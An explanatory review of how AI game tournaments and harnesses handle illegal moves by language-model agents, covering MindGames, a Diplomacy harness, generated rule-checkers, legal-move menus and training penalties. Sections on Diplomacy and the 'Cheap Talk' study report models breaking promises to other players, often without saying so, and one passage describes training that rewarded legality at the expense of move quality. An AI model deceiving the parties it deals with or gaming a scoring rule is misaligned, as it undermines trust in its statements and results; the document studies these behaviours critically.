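The public chess ranking gives a model a second try after an illegal move. Other tournaments replace the move, skip the turn or end the game at once, and the rule used can determine which model wins. In MindGames, a 2025 contest between 944 language-model agents, half of the final Secret Mafia games contained an invalid action. The contest's prisoner's dilemma games had no recorded invalid actions, largely because the engine turned every invalid reply into a legal move.

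### Four ways to respond

After an invalid action, the referee, meaning the part of the engine or harness that handles such actions, can prompt the agent for another action. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a test of models at Chinese chess, measures how often an agent follows a rejected move with a legal one within its next one, two or three actions. The referee can also substitute a random legal move or a fixed default, skip the action, or declare the game lost.

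Some harnesses allow a retry for some errors and penalize others. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), models fought each other on a partly hidden map, with up to three actions per turn. The harness asked again after a malformed reply but discarded an illegal action, so the model lost a third of its turn. Under this mild penalty, GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches although 5.6% of its actions were illegal. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of illegal actions, 1.1%, and won two of its five matches. The sample is very small, but it shows that a model can win under such a rule while making regular errors.

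An invented example shows how much the rule for invalid actions can matter. Models A and B play each other, and A wins 70% of the games in which neither makes an invalid action. B never makes one, while A makes one on 5% of its 20 turns per game, an average of one per game.

| Referee's response | Assumption | Games won by A |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again once, then declare a loss | The second try fails as often as the first | 67% |
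| Play a random legal move | Each one lowers A's chance of winning by 5 points | 65% |
| Skip the turn | Each one lowers A's chance of winning by 10 points | 60% |
| Declare a loss at once | – | 25% |

Under the strictest rule, A gets through its 20 turns in 36% of games (0.95²⁰) and wins 70% of those, or about 25% of all games. A therefore looks like the stronger player under the first three rules and the much weaker one under this one.

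### The MindGames contest

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. The first stage was open, and the final stage was for teams that had played enough games to qualify. One division allowed only open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model.

The agents played four games. In Colonel Blotto, two players each secretly divide 20 troops among three battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round. In the three-player iterated prisoner's dilemma, the players chat and then choose to cooperate with or defect against each opponent. If both players in a pair cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none.

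In Codenames, two teams of two compete to find their own words among 25 on a board. One member of each team knows which words are theirs and gives one-word clues, and the other guesses. Secret Mafia is a version of Werewolf with two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two villagers.

| Game | Response to an invalid action | Final-stage games with a recorded error |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | One retry; two invalid replies in a row lose the game | 8.5% of 1,491 |
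| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game at once; other invalid replies can cost the turn | 38.6% of 879 |
| Secret Mafia | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the software corrects invalid actions by the doctor and detective | 50.3% of 882 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The software replaces the reply with "cooperate" | 0% of 1,012 |

### What the percentages count

Each percentage is the share of games in which at least one player made a recorded error, so having more players creates more chances for an error. If all players were equally likely to make one, Secret Mafia's 50.3% would mean about 11% per player per game. In Codenames, all the recorded errors were illegal clues, which only two of the four players can give, so its 38.6% would mean about 22% per clue-giver per game, about twice the rate in Secret Mafia.

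The rules also determine which errors appear in the record. In Colonel Blotto, the 8.5% covers only games that ended after two invalid replies in a row. If failures were independent, an agent that fails on 10% of its replies would fail twice in a row on only about 1% of its turns. In Codenames, an invalid guess could end a team's turn without counting as an error.

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that every agent replied correctly. The replacement could also change the score. An agent that meant to defect but wrote its choice in the wrong format would cooperate instead, and other players would see it as cooperative. It would get 3 points instead of 5 if its opponent cooperated, or 0 instead of 1 if its opponent defected.

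A few agents made a large share of the errors. In the small-model division of Colonel Blotto, the agent from team Odyssean forfeited 77 of its 79 games, about 60% of all failed Blotto games in the final stage. The same agent had no recorded errors in 152 games of the prisoner's dilemma. Team Corleone's agent won about 73 of its 183 Blotto games, but 71 of those wins came when its opponent forfeited. It won only about two of the other 112 games. If the referee had replaced invalid actions with a random division of troops, Corleone might have had a much worse record.

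Secret Mafia had a similar problem. Seven small-model agents qualified, and their results add up to about 133 six-player games. The agent from team Order of the Phoenix played in 132 of these and made an error in 111. The winner, from team RLGaming, played in 130 and made errors in only 4, but other players made errors in 129 of its games.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly measures how well agents survived other agents' failures. Games cut short by errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, when a full game should take 8 to 12, so they contained little deception or deduction to judge. But nearly all the small-model agents met the same unreliable player, so its errors did not obviously favour any of them.

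The organisers suggest a rule of thumb for other tournaments: a ranking should count as a measure of robustness to opponents' failures if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the failed games typically end before half their expected length. They have also released a fixed set of fairly reliable agents so that developers can test a new agent with fewer forfeits.

### Causes and remedies

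A Codenames clue may not contain any word on the board. If "judge" is on the board, for example, a player may not give it as a clue for "court" and "prison". The agents often broke this rule, perhaps because a board word can be the best link between two others, and the model has to exclude it after finding it.

The team STARS had its model write short programs that compared possible clues with words on the board. Its agent still gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games. The model wrote these checks itself, so they may have contained mistakes. The team In2AI instead penalised invalid actions during training, and its agent gave illegal clues in 4 of 69 games. Both agents used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, but In2AI also trained its agent to play better in general, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

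In2AI's agent also won the any-model division across the three games other than Secret Mafia, narrowly ahead of an entry that used GPT-5 without extra training.

In Colonel Blotto, about 90% of the failures were malformed replies, and most of the rest were illegal divisions of troops. The programs that STARS's model wrote also calculated legal divisions, and neither STARS's agent nor In2AI's forfeited a Blotto game.

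The causes in Secret Mafia are less clear. In 45 games, the recorded error was an attempt to protect an eliminated player, and in 399 it was an "invalid move". Wang and colleagues attribute both to agents losing track of who was still in the game. This explains the 45 games well, but their breakdown classes about 80% of the Secret Mafia failures as replies that the engine could not read, and an agent can make that mistake while knowing who is still in the game.

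Several teams gave their agents a memory. RLGaming added running notes on the other players' likely roles, and its agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After training on games played by a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games. The team Tungsten also found that an untrained 8-billion-parameter model played worse with a memory. Private notes worked much better in Hangman, where the agent had far less to store.

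RLGaming's prompt also listed the agent's own earlier public statements, to keep it consistent. The team measured wins, however, and did not count contradictions.

The share of games with errors fell between the two stages, from 85.4% to 38.6% in Codenames and from 77.9% to 50.3% in Secret Mafia. Some of the decline was probably real improvement, since teams could revise their agents, but many weak agents also dropped out. The number of agents in Codenames fell from 177 to 52.

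### General-purpose models play Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that lets general-purpose models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training or a separate planner like Cicero's.

The harness describes the board region by region. For an Italian army in Venice, the text lists the neighbouring regions, any units there, the nearest foreign units and the shortest paths to supply centres that Italy does not control. The model also receives earlier orders, its relationships with the other players on a scale from enemy to ally, its private diary and a list of legal moves. The printed sample wrongly lists Tyrolia as a supply centre. If the harness sends models the same text, some of their mistakes may come from this error.

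If a model takes more than 30 seconds or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again and, if that fails, orders the unit to hold. This default is mild because a holding unit still defends its region.

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model. If errors were independent, a player with five units would have at least one order rejected on 27% to 53% of turns.

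Orders to support another unit caused particular trouble because they have to name the supporting unit, the unit it supports and usually a destination. The researchers replayed the same turn many times with different prompts, as reported in an appendix to the paper's 2025 preprint. Devstral-Small's orders succeeded more often when the prompt repeated the possible moves in a short list. Adding an explanation of support orders to the prompt, with 12 examples, also helped overall, but mostly with ordinary moves.

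Leaving out the earlier orders helped too. The researchers had noticed that models were influenced by their orders from previous rounds, much as Cicero imitated its own earlier messages.

With this harness, a model needs much less preparation than Cicero did in 2022. Cicero needed millions of training messages, a planner and a large set of filters. A general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters can now finish a game for about a dollar. But the models gave illegal orders that Cicero's planner would have ruled out, and the tests do not show whether they play as well as Cicero.

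These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. In Ricci's 2026 test of 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, between 1.1% and 8.6% of actions were illegal. About 58% of the illegal actions happened because the model lost track of the hidden map, for example when it gave orders to a unit that no longer existed. The newest chess models make illegal moves less often, but they can see the whole board.

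### Broken promises or failed orders?

Duffy and colleagues also measured how often four models kept their promises, using eight games for each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise from France's messages, and another compared it with France's next orders. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%.

How often the four models broke a promise depended heavily on the kind of promise. They broke 66% to 76% of promises to support another unit, 60% to 78% of promises to join an attack, and only 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral. The researchers suggest that the models make promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit them most.

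The harness may have produced part of this pattern. If a model tried to give promised support but wrote an invalid order twice, the harness made the unit hold, and the judge could count the missing support as a broken promise. Holding would usually still keep a promise of neutrality. Invalid orders are too rare overall to explain most of the broken promises, but they were more common among support orders. Comparing the rejected orders with the promises would show how many of the broken promises were failed attempts to give support.

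Models also break promises that are easy to keep. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine leading models announce a choice in simple one-round games and then choose privately. The models broke their promises in about 57% of scenarios, and most did so without mentioning it.

Neither result shows that models have become less honest than Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted Cicero's broken commitments as a share of all its messages, most of which contain no promise. Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises as a share of all promises, which gives a much higher figure for the same behaviour.

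### Why the error rates cannot be ranked

In *LUDOBENCH*, rates of illegal moves ranged from below 1% to about 40%. The researchers described the rules of Ludo but deliberately did not list the legal moves. The harness recorded each illegal answer before replacing it with a random legal move, so the replacement did not hide the error.

The model had to name one of four pieces, so even a guess was often legal. The 40% rate of the weakest model, Qwen-2.5-7B, may therefore be close to guessing in some positions. Its rate was zero in several kinds of position where it had rolled a six and could either bring out a new piece or move an existing one. It was 68% in another kind, where the model could capture a piece or move one towards home.

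In *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026), two models played Exploding Kittens, a card game in which a player loses by drawing the wrong card without protection. The models received a list of legal moves, and the harness replaced any illegal choice with a random one. Gemma-4-31B made 21 illegal choices in 135,319 decisions, or 0.016%, and Qwen3-30B made none.

Qwen3-30B nevertheless won only half its games against a program that moved at random, while Gemma-4-31B won 66%. Programs trained specifically for the game beat both models easily. Similarly, *Legal Is Not Good* found that in its strategy game, small models restricted to legal moves lost most of their games to random play.

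The table compares the rates from five games.

| Game | Invalid actions | Percentage of | Legal moves listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | games, with errors by any of six players | Targets listed at night |
| Diplomacy | 6–14% | orders | Yes |
| *Age of LLM* | 1.1–8.6% | actions | No |
| Ludo | below 1% to about 40% | single prepared positions | No |
| Exploding Kittens | 0–0.016% | decisions | Yes |

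Diplomacy's 6% error rate is lower than Colonel Blotto's 8.5%, but a Diplomacy game that lasts until 1925 has 50 movement turns. At that rate, even a player with only one unit would finish such a game without a rejected order less than 5% of the time. By contrast, Gemma-4-31B's 21 errors affected at most 0.5% of its 4,400 card games.

Converting the rates to the same unit would not make them comparable. The studies tested different models, and only some list the legal moves, which is easier for a model than working out a move from the rules. They also differ in whether they count an invalid first reply when the second is valid. A fair comparison would run the same models in every game, either always or never list the legal moves, and count invalid first replies before the referee intervenes.

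## Keeping moves legal: generated rule-checkers and menus of legal moves

Developers can stop most illegal moves before they reach a tournament's referee. A program can check each move and prompt the model for another if the first is illegal, or the harness can make the model choose from a menu of legal moves. Developers can also train a model with a penalty for illegal moves, though this is less reliable.

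Preventing illegal moves does not always lead to good play. In one 2026 study, a checker helped a small Gemini model beat a larger one. In another, two small models with a menu of legal moves played worse than a program that chose from the same menu at random.

### A model that writes its own checker

Programmers usually write move checkers by hand, which takes work for every new game. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, write the checkers instead. They used 145 one-player and two-player games from the TextArena collection, including chess, blackjack and Sudoku. Some of these games print the legal moves next to the position, so the researchers removed those lists, which the code could have copied.

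The code has two main functions. The checker takes the text of the board and a move, and returns whether the move is legal. The proposer takes the board and returns a legal move. The system develops them in a loop:

1. Gemini reads a description of the game and writes both functions.
2. The code plays ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps, and stops when it makes an illegal move or crashes.
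3. The system collects up to five of the failed steps, with the error messages.
4. Gemini rewrites the code. If the checker accepted the illegal move, Gemini revises both functions. If the checker rejected it, Gemini revises only the proposer.
5. The loop ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

The system keeps the earlier versions, so a bad rewrite does not ruin the search. It uses Thompson sampling to decide which version to revise next. It draws a random guess at each version's quality, based on the share of legal moves so far, and picks the version with the highest guess. This usually selects good versions, but sometimes selects ones that have had little testing.

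The search took an average of 14.5 rounds for the 32 games the researchers used in later tests, though chess took 64. In new test runs with the finished code, 100% of moves were legal in all 145 games.

During real play, Gemini proposes a move and the checker tests it. If it fails, Gemini gets a warning that the move was illegal and tries again. Only moves that pass reach the referee.

The table shows five of the 16 single-player games in which Lou and colleagues tested this arrangement. Scores run from 0 to 1.

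| Game | Legal moves, Gemini alone | Legal moves, with checker | Score, Gemini alone | Score, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Bandit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Some illegal moves still got through in seven of the 16 games, although the paper's abstract says the harness prevents them all. A likely reason is that the code was developed using moves it generated itself, which did not include some of the mistakes Gemini makes. A checker can pass every test on those moves and still miss an unfamiliar illegal move.

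A checker can also be too strict. The search rewards code for making legal moves, so a chess checker that never allowed castling could still score 100%. Lou and colleagues do not report how often their checkers rejected a legal move.

### What the checker did for Gemini's play

Across the 16 single-player games, the checker raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score from 0.67 to 0.75. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a checker, averaged 0.71. The improvement was large in Peg Jump and Rush Hour, where Flash had often tried illegal moves. In Fifteen Puzzle, the checker prevented most illegal moves, but Flash still could not solve the puzzle. Flash's score fell in Bandit, where the share of legal moves did not change. The drop is probably due to chance, as there were only 20 matches per game.

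In 16 two-player games, each played 40 times, Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of matches against Flash without a checker.

These results show that a small model with a checker can beat a larger model without one, but not that the small model chooses better moves. Pro also played illegal moves, which made up 19% of its moves in Minesweeper. Lou and colleagues report illegal-move rates only for the single-player games, so it is unclear how many matches Pro lost because of illegal moves. Giving Pro the same checker would have been a fairer test of the two models' play.

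### Code that plays alone

Lou and colleagues also had Gemini write code that chooses every move, so that no language model runs during the game. For this version, the search scored each program by

H = 0 after an illegal move, and otherwise H = 0.5 + 0.5r

where r is the game's own score between 0 and 1. A program therefore had to play legally before it got any credit for playing well. The search took an average of 89 rounds.

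The Minesweeper program, for example, uses the numbers on the board to work out which cells must be safe. If no cell is certain to be safe, it estimates the risk of each remaining cell and picks the least risky one.

| Player | Average score in 16 single-player games |
|---|---|
| Code alone | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with checker | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 |
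| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.64 |

The code's lead over GPT-5.2 with high reasoning depends on a few games. GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the code in three, and they tied in eight. The code was far ahead in Fifteen Puzzle (0.60 against 0.18) and Peg Jump (1.00 against 0.43). Only 78% of GPT-5.2's moves in Peg Jump were legal, so a checker might have helped it too.

The GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640, while the finished code costs almost nothing to run. This comparison leaves out the cost of writing the code, which a developer pays only once per game.

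The researchers did not try this with two-player games. In these games, a program usually has to search through the opponent's possible replies, which requires code that can simulate the whole game.

### Checking the figure from the Kaggle chess contest

Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the 2025 chess contest run by Kaggle, a Google-owned company that hosts machine-learning competitions. They use this result to show why rule-checkers are needed.

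The 78% cannot come from the contest's public knockout in August 2025, because Flash played only four games there, losing them all to Grok 4 (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*), and no share of four games comes to 78%.

The 78% figure probably comes from the games that Kaggle ran in the background to rank the models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) quotes the organisers as saying that each pair of models played more than 40 games. The figure can't be checked against the later technical report on Game Arena by Kaggle and Google DeepMind, because that report covers newer models and leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash.

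A high figure is still plausible. In the knockout, a model forfeited a game if it failed four times in a row to make a legal move. Kimi K2 lost all four of its games to o3 this way, each within eight moves. Pinhata reports that checkmates outnumbered forfeits in only one of the first day's four matches, and it was not Flash's. If every game ended in checkmate or forfeit, Flash forfeited at least two of its four games.

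Forfeits this common also suggest that the errors came in bunches. If each attempt failed independently with probability q, the chance of forfeiting a 40-move game would be

1 − (1 − q⁴)⁴⁰

This is only 0.4% when q is 10%. To reach 78%, q would have to be about 44%. A model with a much lower average rate could still forfeit often if it kept failing in the same difficult positions. Game Arena's harness makes such repeated failures more likely because it tells the model that a move is invalid but not why.

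The newer models in the technical report failed much less often. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. Where retries were frequent, only about 10% to 20% came in the first half of the game. One common mistake was leaving the king in check.

### How a menu works, token by token

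A checker rejects an illegal move after the model has written it. With constrained choice, the model cannot write it at all. The software restricts tokens as OpenAI's does for output formats, but it allows only the set A of tokens that could continue a legal move. It then rescales their probabilities:

P′(t | context) = P(t | context) / Σ P(a | context), where the sum runs over all a in A

The result is always legal, but it may not be the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability. In the chess position where Black's knight on c6 is pinned and cannot take the pawn on d4, suppose the model considers only four moves and writes the piece before the rest of the move. The probabilities in this table are invented.

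| Move | Model's own probability | Restricted at each token | Restricted to whole legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nxd4 (illegal) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| exd4 | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Bd7 | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Nf6 | 5% | 65% | 12.5% |

The model starts with "N" 65% of the time, mostly as the start of Nxd4. The software allows the "N", since another knight can legally go to f6. It then blocks "xd4", which leaves only "f6". The model therefore plays Nf6 65% of the time, although it originally gave that move a probability of only 5%.

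A harness can largely avoid this problem by numbering the legal moves and asking the model for a number. Each choice is then usually a single token, so the model does not generate part of a move before the software blocks the rest.

### Legal moves that lose to random play

*Legal Is Not Good*, by Federico Lucca, tested numbered menus in a strategy game called hexfolk. Lucca wrote the game in November 2026, so no model could have seen it in training. Two players move units around an island of 121 hexagons, capture villages and spend a currency called stars. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or having the higher score after 30 rounds. Each turn can include several actions and ends when the player chooses "end turn".

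Lucca pre-registered the study, writing down the questions and expected answers before running the games. The main tests used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B. When they answered in free text, 2,966 of Llama's 3,026 decisions and 2,983 of Ministral's 3,032 were invalid. Each invalid decision ended the turn, and neither model won a game.

With the menu, neither model made an invalid move. Both still lost most of their games against a program that picked legal actions at random, which Lucca had expected them to beat with the menu. Llama won 5 of its 50 games, lost 37 and drew 8. Ministral won 1, lost 47 and drew 2. Each model also lost all 50 of its games against a program that followed a short list of priorities, such as capturing a city whenever possible.

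One reason is that the models ended their turns early. "End turn" made up 52% of Llama's actions and 71% of Ministral's, compared with 26% for the random program in the same games. If a player takes a other actions per turn, the share of "end turn" is

1 / (a + 1)

so these figures correspond to about 0.9, 0.4 and 2.8 other actions per turn. The models left units at home and stars unspent. When Llama ended a turn, it typically had 20 stars left, and Ministral had 32. The random program had 6.

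A rule-checker allows a player to end a turn early, which is legal and can be sensible. But in a game about expanding and capturing, a player who does little falls behind one who acts at random.

Short turns cannot be the whole explanation. Another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, took 2.7 other actions per turn, about as many as the random program, but won only 15 of 50 games against it, losing 20 and drawing 15. Lucca also noticed the pattern of short turns only after the games had been played, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

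The order of the menu might also have mattered, because "end turn" always came last. Lucca repeated the test with the menu in random order, using copies of Llama and Qwen on a local computer. Neither model did clearly better. Llama's turns were about as long as before, but Qwen took 1.1 actions per turn besides "end turn", down from 2.7.

In this test, Llama often chose by position. It picked the first item on the menu in 62% of decisions, compared with the 22% expected from random choice. Because the menu was shuffled, the first item was a random move, so much of Llama's play may have had little to do with the state of the game.

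The answer format may have made things worse, since the models could reply only with a number and had no room to reason first. Lucca did not test this.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

Choosing from a menu does not by itself make a model play badly. Lucca also tested two decision models, which assign a probability to each option instead of writing text. Against the random program, Google's model won 40 of 50 games and the other, Nimble, won all 50. Against the program with the list of priorities, Google's model lost every game, while Nimble won 20 and lost 27. Neither model made an invalid move, so the difference in their results came from the quality of their choices.

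Lucca tested none of the leading models. Kolasani and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in their 2025 chess tests, where only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat a random player. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, never lost through invalid actions but drew nearly every game.

This is unlikely to apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which play chess well without a menu. They also make few illegal moves in some newer games. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game with limited vision, the three top-ranked models gave 19,925 attack orders, all at targets they could see. An audit of their 270 games also found no violations of the rules on resources, movement or attack range. For such models, a checker or a menu would prevent few errors, and any remaining weakness would be in which legal moves they choose.

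### Training with a penalty

Training can make a model less likely to propose illegal moves. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) first trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to imitate 12,002 examples of good chess moves with explanations. After this stage, only 38% of its moves on 100 new positions were legal, and it falsely announced checkmate 28 times.

Kshirsagar then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers for each position, a program scored them, and the training made answers with above-average scores more likely. An answer scored −1 if it was illegal, unreadable or falsely claimed checkmate, and +1 if it correctly recognised a checkmate. Any other legal move scored

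exp(−c / 120)

where c is how much worse the move was than the best one, in hundredths of a pawn, according to the chess program Stockfish. The best move scored 1, and a move that lost the equivalent of a pawn scored 0.43. Even a terrible legal move scored more than an illegal one.

After this training, 52% of the model's moves were legal. In a version that reasoned by passing numbers from step to step instead of writing words, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. With 100 test positions, gains of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. False checkmate claims fell to zero in both versions, which is much stronger evidence that the penalty worked.

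The moves did not get better in either version. An earlier scoring rule, which added points for legality to points for quality, made them worse. The model could gain points more easily through legality than through quality, so it learned to make legal moves at the expense of good ones.

The silent version also probably had not learned to check its moves before answering, since it played about as well when Kshirsagar replaced its silent reasoning with random noise. The training seems to have changed which moves the model favoured from the start.

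A penalty is more likely to be enough when the legal moves never change. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on games with two possible actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The model answered with one token and was penalized for any token other than the two action letters. It only had to learn which two letters to use, whereas a chess model has to work out the legal moves in each new position.

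### What each remedy requires

Listing the legal moves in the prompt is the simplest remedy and requires the least from the developer. It helped some chess models, but a model can still output a move that isn't on the list.

| Remedy | Information about the game | Access to the model | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in the prompt | All legal moves, every turn | Text only | The model can choose a move that is not listed |
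| Constrained choice | All legal moves, every turn | Control over its tokens, directly or through a service | Legal moves can be bad |
| Generated checker | A description of the game and a simulator that reports illegal moves | Text only | The checker can accept illegal moves or reject legal ones |
| Code that plays alone | The same, plus the score of each game | Text only, while it writes the code | Hard to write for two-player games |
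| Penalty in training | A program that can judge each move | Ability to train it | Illegal moves become rarer but do not stop |

A generated rule-checker is useful when an agent can practise in a simulator but cannot get the legal moves from the tournament's engine. When the engine does supply them, restricting the agent to that list is more reliable.

None of these remedies can generally stop an agent from making false statements in conversation. They all depend on software that can decide whether a move is legal, and the rules of Diplomacy or Werewolf allow players to say almost anything. Lou and colleagues left nine TextArena games, including Mafia and Codenames, out of their study because players act in free text. If an agent denied having made a promise, the engine would have no error to report.

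Restricting an agent to a menu of messages would not solve this either. "I will support your attack" could be on the menu every turn, whether or not the agent planned to do so. Cicero's orders were always legal, but it still needed separate filters for its messages.

A penalty can work for false checkmate claims because Stockfish can test claims about the position. A developer could also penalise an agent for telling an opponent that their queen is gone when it is still on the board. In Werewolf, however, penalising every false statement would train the werewolves to reveal their role.
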